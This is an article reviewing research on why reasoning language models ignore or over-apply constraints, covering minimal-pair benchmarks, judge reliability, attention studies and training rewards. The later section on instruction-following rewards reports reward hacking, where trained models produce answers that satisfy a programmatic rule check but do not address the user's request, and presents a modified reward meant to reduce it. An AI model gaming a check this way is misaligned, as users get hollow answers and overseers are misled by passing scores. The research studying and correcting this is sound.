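If an instruction fixes 30 failures in a set of 100 requests and causes 5 new ones, the pass rate rises by 25 points. This check is useful, but all the requests are impossible, so a model that objected to everything would pass every one. The test also needs similar requests that are possible, such as carrying water in an ordinary spoon.

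### A judge that had been told the constraint

A program can easily read two-option answers. To judge free-form advice, researchers often use another language model and give it notes on what the question tests. Using the same notes for both halves of a pair seems natural.

Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a judge to grade 480 answers from which a program had already extracted the choices. In one run, they gave the judge only the question, the correct answer and the model's response. In the other, they also gave it the scenario's shared notes, which included the constraint from the Active version, for example that a drive-through requires a vehicle.

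Without the notes, the judge agreed with the program on all 480 answers. With them, it still agreed on all 360 answers to prompts where the constraint held, but on only 25 of the 120 answers to Removed prompts. It marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to Removed prompts wrong because it applied the constraint that the edit had removed. This is the same error that the test is meant to detect in the models.

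The judge for the older benchmark did receive a note when the constraint no longer applied, but two people who regraded 300 answers still agreed with it less often on those prompts (87% and 75%) than on the others (89% to 97%). Graders should be checked separately on each half of a pair, because high overall agreement can hide lower agreement on one half.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, an August 2026 companion paper by Li and colleagues, reports far more over-application than these results show. In that paper, step-by-step prompting cut DeepSeek R1's accuracy on Removed prompts by 57 points. In CORE-100, where a program read the choices, a similar instruction lowered the same model's accuracy by about one point. The companion paper used a language model as its only judge, and its data came from May, before the pairs were validated in July.

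The paper also reports that turning thinking on made four models apply constraints almost everywhere. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on Removed prompts fell from 76% to between 17% and 20%. But the paper's appendix explains that DeepSeek R1 always thinks before it answers and that it ignored the requested thinking budget. The model was therefore doing much the same thing in both cases, so the drop probably comes from the measurement. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 also include an impossible accuracy of −0.02.

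A judge that enforced the wrong constraint could cause such a collapse, though nobody has shown that this one did. Either way, the claim that thinking causes over-application needs better evidence, and CORE-100 can't provide it because the team left every model at its provider's default reasoning setting.

### What other designs can show

Minimal pairs answer one question, whether the answer changes when the constraint does. Other designs answer different ones:

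| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A single altered prompt | That a model gives an answer the constraint rules out | Whether a right answer came from the constraint or from habit |
| A minimal pair | Whether the answer changes with the constraint | How the model arrived at the change |
| A stated requirement and a matched irrelevant clause | Whether the information helps more than extra text does | Whether the model also acts on it where it does not apply |
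| Varied cue strength | How far the cue moves the answer, and where the answer flips | What the constraint adds, unless there is a control without it |
| Thinking on and off | What the trace changes in the same model | Whether a gain is better judgement or just more caution |
| Reading the trace | Whether the model mentions the constraint and what follows | Whether the mention affected the answer |

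A single altered prompt is still enough to show a failure. A model that answers 21 for the infertile rabbits is wrong, whatever it would answer for fertile ones. But a correct answer to one prompt doesn't show that the model used the constraint, so the second prompt is needed to confirm a success. The second prompt also shows whether a remedy reduces errors on altered problems but adds them on ordinary ones. Yan and colleagues tested a reminder to read literally, and it nearly halved Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on ordinary problems.

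Varying the strength of a cue, as the distance tests on the car wash question did, reveals more than a single pair can. But it needs a control in which the model's preferred answer changes as the cue gets stronger. Li and colleagues had to set aside two such tests. One varied how much time a person would save by moving an object of 400 to 600 pounds alone. In the control, no amount of time saved changed the models' preferred answer, so there was no turning point to compare. The other asked whether a nearby shop could repair a tyre, and gave the shop increasingly car-related names. By the end, the shop was a full-service petrol station with a car care centre, which might well repair tyres.

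Comparing thinking on and off works best when the model is tested on both halves of a pair in each setting. Suppose thinking raises pA from 0.7 to 0.9. If pR stays at 0.2, selectivity rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the trace has made the model more discerning. If pR also rises, to 0.4, selectivity stays at 0.5 and the model has only become more cautious. No reliable published comparison of this kind seems to exist for unstated requirements.

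Traces can help explain a result that a pair has established. Jo scored the answer and the mention of the constraint separately, which revealed correct answers that never mentioned the car's role. The p-pass@1 score from ReasoningTrap combines the two. Mentions are hard to detect, though. The companion paper counts one whenever a response shares at least two content words with the description of the constraint, so "You can leave the car at home, since you aren't washing it" could count even though it correctly sets the constraint aside.

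Two measurement problems weaken the paper's finding that prompts increase mentions of a constraint without improving judgement. The program that detects mentions doesn't distinguish applying a constraint from dismissing it, and the judge that evaluates the answers may be unreliable.

### Memorised questions, repeated answers and forced choices

Testing with a pair of prompts partly protects against memorised answers. If a model has only learned to answer "drive" when a question mentions a car wash, it will get the gift card version wrong and its selectivity will not improve. This protection weakens once both halves of a pair are public. CORE-100's prompts are due for release, so testers will need new pairs to confirm high scores from future models.

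Repeated sampling addresses a different problem, which is that a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. When Jo found 17 correct answers in 20, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 62% to 97%. The later result of 100 out of 100 puts it above 96%. But both results come from one question, and sampling it more would not show how the model does on others. CORE-100 samples each prompt seven times, which shows how consistent a model is, but the number of scenarios limits what can be concluded about each kind of requirement, and only 16 scenarios test presence.

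Requiring consistency can also bring back the one-sided problem. Li and colleagues count how many of the 400 prompts each model got right at least six times out of seven. The count pools all four versions of each scenario, and the constraint holds in three of them, so a model that always chose the constrained action would score 75%. They state that the count ranks the models in the same order as balanced accuracy, but in their figures DeepSeek R1 drops from second to fifth and GPT-5.4 rises from ninth to seventh.

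Offering only two options, as CORE-100 does, makes grading nearly automatic, and the program could read at least 99.3% of every model's answers. But the format rules out some good responses, such as "Drive, unless the car is already there" or asking whether the car wash collects vehicles. The options may also act as a hint. Someone who asks an assistant to plan a morning of errands usually doesn't offer it a choice between walking and driving, so the assistant has to notice the need for the car while planning everything else. CORE-100 does not measure how often a model would notice it in that situation.

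## Proposed explanations and the evidence for each

Researchers offer three main explanations for why reasoning models ignore constraints. A learned habit may outweigh the constraint, the network may give too little attention to the words that state it, or training may reward right answers to standard problems and so strengthen the model's tendency to use standard solutions. Each is a causal claim with several premises, some of which have much better evidence than others.

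### A learned habit outweighs the constraint

When a prompt resembles many others, the usual answer starts out more likely than the alternatives. A constraint, like any other text in the prompt, may lower the odds of that answer by only a limited amount. If that isn't enough to make another answer more likely, the model still gives the usual one.

Both premises have direct evidence. Fascendini and colleagues found that the better a model could recite a riddle, the worse it did on the altered version, as one would expect if memory creates the head start. The distance curves for the car wash question show that the need to bring the car lowered the score for walking by a limited amount but did not rule walking out. The models in that test answered without reasoning first.

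This explanation predicts that weaker cues should produce more right answers, and that moving a famous puzzle to an unfamiliar setting should help even if the logic stays the same. Both happened in the experiments described earlier. The explanation does not account for why models that recalled the riddles equally well adapted so differently to the changes.

The explanation is also hard to disprove, because a large enough head start can account for any error. Researchers could test it by measuring the head start and the effect of the constraint separately, then using both to predict the answer to a new prompt. The coffee shop comparison comes close to such a test, but nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for altered puzzles.

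Some traces handle the constraint correctly but still end in an answer that ignores it, which is harder to explain. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace in which a small Llama model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, adds 66 and 50 in base 7, where the digits run from 0 to 6 and the second column counts sevens. The model correctly works out that 6 + 5 makes 11, which is one group of seven with 4 left over, so it should write 4 and carry 1. The answer is therefore 146, but the model gives 116, the sum in base 10.

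A habit could still cause this error, since the model computes new probabilities for every token and "116" is a very common continuation of "66 + 50 =". But the correct digit was already in the trace, a few lines above the answer, and habit doesn't explain why that digit had so little effect. It also doesn't explain why a model would change "permanently infertile" to "temporarily infertile" after copying the condition correctly.

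### Too little attention to the constraint

Attention is the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. Each time the model produces a token, an attention unit, called a head, does the following:

1. It computes a list of numbers called a query from the latest token, and a key and a value from every token so far.
2. It compares the query with each key and turns the match scores into weights. The weights are positive and add up to one.
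3. It multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on.

The weight of a token is:

weight = e^(its match score) ÷ (sum of e^(match score) over all tokens so far)

According to the attention explanation, a constraint can affect the answer only if the model places enough attention weight on the words that state it. As the reasoning trace grows, weight shifts to other text, and the constraint loses its influence.

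In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues tested whether step-by-step reasoning reduces a model's attention to the rules in its prompt, mainly using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. GPT-4o marked the words that stated each rule. The researchers then ran the model with and without reasoning and measured the attention weight on those words as it wrote its answer, averaged over all the heads in each layer. Reasoning lowered this average in most cases. The drop was larger where reasoning had made the model break a rule than where it had helped, especially in the early and middle layers.

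Some drop in attention to the constraint is inevitable, though, because attention weights always add up to one. If a model spread its attention evenly over 100 tokens, each would get 1%. After a trace of 400 more tokens, each would get 0.2%, even though the model still treated the constraint like any other text. The measure also includes only attention to the words in the prompt. If the trace restates the constraint, weight may move to the copy without any loss of information.

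Comparing cases where reasoning hurt with cases where it helped avoids part of this problem, because both have a reasoning trace. But the lower attention to the rule could be a result of breaking it rather than the cause. For example, an answer that breaks a word limit is longer, so its later tokens spread their attention over more text, which lowers the average weight on the rule.

### Too much attention to the constraint

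*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, January 2026) found higher attention to constraints in failed answers. The researchers took problems that a model had already solved and added five constraints to the prompt. Each constraint described a feature of the model's own solution, such as its length or method, so that solution already met all five.

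Models still failed many of the problems they had solved before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again solved 91.4% of the problems it had previously solved, and GLM-Z1-32B again solved 64.9%, averaged over mathematics, code, and questions that combine several facts. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly worked out that three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, then gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

The constraints caused only part of this loss. As a control, Qi and colleagues had six models solve longer paraphrases of the mathematics problems with no constraints added. The models lost an average of 5.4% of their successes on the paraphrases and 10.6% on the versions with constraints. The first loss is about half the size of the second, though Qi and colleagues call it negligible.

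The team then measured attention in seven models on the mathematics problems. For each head, they found the smallest set of tokens that together received half the weight, and calculated:

score = (constraint tokens' share of that set) ÷ (constraint tokens' share of the whole text)

The score is 3 if constraint words make up 5% of the text and 15% of the set. Unlike the average in *When Thinking Fails*, this score does not fall just because the text gets longer. The researchers averaged it over the last four layers. Failed answers had higher scores than successful ones for most of their length, and the gap was widest near the end.

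The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because they define failure differently. Li, Yu and colleagues counted broken rules, while Qi and colleagues counted wrong solutions to the task. Too little attention to a rule could cause a model to break it, and too much could cause the model to get the task wrong.

In a programming task, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed an added constraint but broke one in the original request. The prompt specified a function called "are_intervals_intersecting", and the added constraint required the word "close" in a function or variable name. The model renamed the function "are_close_intervals_intersecting", although it could have kept the required name and put the word in a variable. Similarly, in the MathIF experiment that repeated the rules just before the answer, the models followed more rules but solved fewer problems.

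But the studies also used different formulas, layers and models, and nobody seems to have applied both formulas to the same answers. The late rise in attention could also result from failure, because models often check their work against the instructions near the end, and one that has gone wrong may have more to check.

### Changing attention to test its effect

Attention weights alone cannot show why a model gave an answer. A token with a large weight can contribute little if its value vector contains nothing useful, and a small weight may be enough to pass on a simple fact. Information also moves between tokens from layer to layer. After the early layers, the token for "pair" may already encode that the rabbits are infertile, so later layers can use that fact without attending to "infertile" itself.

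*Lost in the Noise*, by Lee, Jo and colleagues, found that models focused disproportionately on distractors. This finding alone doesn't establish that the models' attention caused their answers. To test that, researchers have to change the attention and see whether the answer changes.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*) tested models on questions with typing errors in one word in ten, such as "expkains" for "explains". Swapping neighbouring letters lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on school mathematics from 84.5% to 56.9%, while adding fillers such as "um" hardly changed it. Wrong keystrokes lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy over four tests more with thinking on (from 90.5% to 75.8%) than with it off (from 90.8% to 81.5%).

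Errors in the prompt break familiar words into unusual tokens, which attract a lot of attention. The amount of attention diverted from the useful text did not predict which answers would go wrong, which weakens the explanation that this diversion causes the failures. In 237 cases, the only significant predictor was whether a number contained an error. When one did, the model went from right to wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% otherwise.

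A controlled version gave a similar result. Damaging the words needed for the solution lowered accuracy by 21 points, while damaging an irrelevant sentence of the same length lowered it by 2.5 points. The damaged words attracted attention in both versions.

The team then repaired the attention and the content of the tokens separately. They recorded the match scores while the model read the clean text, then used them in place of the model's own scores when it read the damaged text. In another condition, they restored the clean tokens but left the attention as it was, and in a third they restored both. They calculated recovery as:

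recovery = (accuracy after repair − accuracy with errors) ÷ (accuracy without errors − accuracy with errors)

| What was restored | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Content only | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

Restoring attention alone made all four models worse, clearly in every case except Mistral's. Restoring both recovered about half to three quarters of the loss in three models. Each result comes from only 100 problems, so the margins of error are wide, and Qwen's result for restoring both could be due to chance.

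In a separate test, reducing the attention given to unusual tokens lowered accuracy by up to 31 points. The models apparently used the damaged words to work out what the text meant, so attention that looked misdirected was partly useful.

These experiments don't test ignored constraints directly, but they show that restoring a normal attention pattern can make answers worse and that a heavily attended distractor can be nearly harmless. Boosting attention to "permanently infertile" might still help in the rabbit puzzle, because the phrase is spelled correctly there. Senthil Kumar also changed a network's internal activations, using activation patching, but the results are hard to interpret because the patches should have had no effect.

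### Training that rewards standard solutions

The training explanation is that the reward in mathematics often depends only on the final answer. On standard problems, a standard method earns the reward whether or not the model first checks that the method's conditions hold. Training then reinforces using the method but not checking its conditions, and the model later uses the method where it does not apply.

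The premise about the reward is true of some training recipes, such as Open-Reasoner-Zero's. The premise about standard problems is plausible, although no one seems to have counted the training problems in which skipping the check lowers a model's reward. The main uncertainty is whether such training makes models worse at following constraints.

Fu and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families and found that the reasoning models did worse on two tests of instruction following, IFEval and FollowBench. They conclude that training on long reasoning traces and reinforcement learning for reasoning both improve problem-solving but weaken instruction following.

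Qi and colleagues give scores for four families that show the same pattern. The table has the share of IFEval instructions that each model followed:

| Family | Ordinary instruction tuning | Training on long traces | Reinforcement learning for mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.8% | 49.9% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.7% | 82.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.4% | 82.4% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.9% | 82.6% |

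The ordinary model scores best in every row, but the table doesn't compare one model before and after training. DeepSeek trained the models in the "long traces" column from versions without the ordinary instruction tuning. The two lowest scores in the last column, 29.0% and 52.8%, are for Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Those models may follow fewer instructions because nobody trained them to do so, rather than because reasoning training damaged the ability.

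The 14B row contains a better comparison. AceReason-Nemotron-14B is the distilled model in that row with reinforcement learning added, and it scores slightly higher, at 83.6% against 82.8%. But on MathIF, DeepScaleR, which is the smallest distilled DeepSeek model with reinforcement learning on mathematics added, scored lower than the model it started from. It followed every rule in 61 prompts (14.5%), against 72 (17.1%) for the original. That difference could easily be chance.

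Other developers trained DeepScaleR to follow length instructions as well as to answer correctly. The resulting L1 models followed every MathIF rule in 19.8% of prompts. This fits the idea that models learn to do what training rewards, though some MathIF rules limit length, and L1 was trained to follow such limits.

A model that ignores constraints can look robust to them, because they do little to distract it from the problem. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B may also be an example. When Qi and colleagues added constraints, it kept 95.8% of its mathematical successes, more than the other two 32B models in the table. They suggest that reinforcement learning may make models more robust. But on MathIF, the same model followed every rule in only 15.5% of prompts, and the added rules did not hurt its mathematics at all.

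### Solutions without reasons

According to the training explanation, models also learn methods without learning when to use them. The best evidence for this comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who point out that a training solution usually shows one successful method but not why the writer chose it. A model that learns from many such solutions may pick a method because of irrelevant features of the prompt.

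One test of this explanation used chains of simple equations. In each problem, two chains start from the same variable, but only one leads to the variable in the question. The training solutions followed the right chain without explaining why. As two small models trained on these solutions, they became better at solving a problem in a single attempt, but the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed rose and then fell. By the end of training, the models were about as confident when they chose the wrong chain as when they chose the right one. Reordering the equations could change which chain they chose, even though the order doesn't affect the answer.

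The team then added one line to each training solution that listed the variables the target depends on and named the chain to take. With this reason included, Qwen2.5-0.5B solved 93% of the problems in one attempt and almost all within two. More training did not reduce its success over many attempts. Without these reasons, reinforcement learning led to the same decline as training on written solutions.

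Starting the trace with "Okay" instead of a word such as "To" usually made larger models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reason for longer and check their work. Depending on the opening, accuracy on mathematics tests varied by up to 20% and response length by up to 5.8 times. When the Llama model from the base 7 example started with "Okay", it converted the numbers to base 10, checked the sum and correctly answered 146.

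The same opening could make answers to simple questions worse. A 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece when its response began with "The". When the response began with "Okay", the model considered Athens several times and then answered Thessaloniki.

The choice of method can therefore depend on a word unrelated to the problem. For the rabbit puzzle, this suggests that training solutions should start with "every pair is fertile and none dies, so the Fibonacci sequence applies" instead of with the sequence itself. Nobody seems to have tested this on altered puzzles. The study measures loss of variety in correct solutions, mostly in small models, so its link to ignored constraints is indirect. The study also supports the habit explanation, since the first word acts much like a cue.

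### Rewarding models for following instructions

If models ignore constraints because training doesn't reward following them, adding a reward should help. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues tried this in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), using rules that a program can check. They added one or more of these rules to ordinary requests, had the model answer each prompt 16 times, and rewarded it for the rules it followed.

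The training raised the IFEval score of Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, from 81.1% to 92.2%. IFEval tests kinds of rules that appeared in the training, so the researchers also wrote IFBench, which tests other kinds. The model's IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, which shows that the training carries over to unfamiliar rules, though the model still failed more than half the time.

The gain also depended on the specific limits in the training prompts. The model did worse when the training prompts allowed between 20 and 40 sentences and the test prompts between 1 and 20 than when the two ranges overlapped. It had partly learned the particular limits instead of how to follow a limit in general.

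Training with the reward lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, only from 84.3% to 83.2%, but it lowered the score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to general requests, from 33.5% to 21.3%. Pyatkin and colleagues found that trained models tend to prioritize the rule over the task. If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, many ordinary models write a good recipe with repeated words, while the trained models tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe.

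Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured this cost in October 2026. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with thinking on and off, and Tülu 3. They then tested a modified reward, called CALIF, on the same models. These are the averages on IFBench, with GPT-5.6 Sol judging how well each response answers the request:

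| Training | Constraints satisfied | Quality of the answer (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 27.0% | 4.5 |
| Reward for constraints only | 44.9% | 3.0 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.6 |

CALIF uses the original model to estimate whether a response still answers the request. It computes how probable each response would be if the prompt contained only the request, without the constraint. It then compares this with two responses from the original model, one written with the constraint and one without it:

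- If the new response is less probable than the one written with the constraint, it gets the ordinary reward for the rules it follows.
- If its probability lies between the two, it gets the same reward plus a bonus of 0.1, provided that it follows at least one rule.
- If it is more probable than the one written without the constraint, it gets nothing. Without this limit, training favoured predictable text such as repeated phrases.

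The bonus is small, but group relative policy optimization compares attempts at the same prompt, so even a small difference can affect what the model learns. CALIF gained 7.7 points, less than half the simple reward's 17.9. On prompts where training turned a failure into a success, average quality fell by 2.05 points with the simple reward and by 0.28 with CALIF. Much of the simple reward's larger gain seems to come from responses that follow the rule but don't properly address the request.

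Frontier models can also give answers that pass the program's check but ignore the user's actual request. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a good explanation when it received one of the requests alone. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,".

The simple reward also did not reliably improve other kinds of instruction following. On three tests with broader criteria, it beat the untrained models in 14 of 45 comparisons, while CALIF beat them in 40. Other projects try to reward models for following instructions that a program cannot check. *VerIF* (2025) uses a reasoning model as the judge, and *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025) trains a reward model on pairs of responses, one written with a constraint in the prompt and one without it.

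These results support the claim that training rewards affect how well models follow constraints. They don't show that a missing reward for following constraints caused the original failures, because extra practice could help whatever the cause. Almost all the rules also concern the form of the answer, such as avoiding commas, and a reward for following that kind of rule does not teach a model to check a condition in the problem itself, such as whether the rabbits can breed.

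### Compatible explanations and how to separate them

The explanations can all be true at once, because they concern different stages. Training may create the head start, the habit explanation describes how it competes with the constraint, and weak attention may be one reason the constraint has too little effect. They also fit some failures better than others:

| Failure | Learned habit | Weak attention | Training |
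|---|---|---|---|
| Old answer to an altered puzzle | Fits well | Possible but untested | Plausible, with indirect evidence |
| Condition stated in the trace, then set aside | Explains the old answer, not the change of mind | Fits poorly if the trace repeats the condition | Plausible if training never required the check |
| Unstated requirement | Fits the distance curves | Hard to apply, as no words state the requirement | Plausible but untested |
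| Broken rule about form | Fits when normal writing breaks the rule | Some correlational evidence | Rewards help, at a cost |
| Distracting text | Explains little | Plausible, but the cause is unclear | Plausible if training problems rarely contain useless details |
| Instruction missing from a summary | Does not apply | Does not apply | May explain why the summary omitted it |

An experiment with the rabbit puzzle could separate the habit and attention explanations. Researchers would write the puzzle in its familiar wording, once with fertile rabbits and once with infertile ones, then rewrite each version in an unfamiliar setting with the same logic. For all four versions, they would measure the log-odds of the Fibonacci answer against the answer "one pair".

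Suppose the score, meaning the log-odds of the old answer, is +4 for the fertile pair and +2 for the infertile pair in the familiar wording, and +1 and −1 in the unfamiliar setting. The constraint lowers the score by 2 in both, but the model still gives the old answer to the infertile version 88% of the time in the familiar wording and 27% in the unfamiliar one. That result would favour the habit explanation, because the only difference is how strongly the model prefers the old answer before the constraint is added.

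If the constraint instead lowered the score by 2 in the unfamiliar setting and by only 0.5 in the familiar one, the familiar wording would be weakening the constraint's effect. Researchers could then increase the network's attention to "permanently infertile" and, as a separate control, to an irrelevant phrase of the same length. If only the first change restored the missing effect, weak attention would be a likely cause. If neither change restored it, the network would probably be losing the information in some other way.

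To test the training explanation, researchers would need to train copies of one model with the same reward on equal numbers of problems. One copy would train on only standard problems, and another on pairs of standard and altered problems. If the explanation is right, constraints in new puzzles should come to affect the first copy's answers less and the second copy's answers more. A third copy could train on standard problems whose solutions state why the method applies. If it improved as much as the second, the lack of stated reasons in the training data would matter more than the lack of altered problems.
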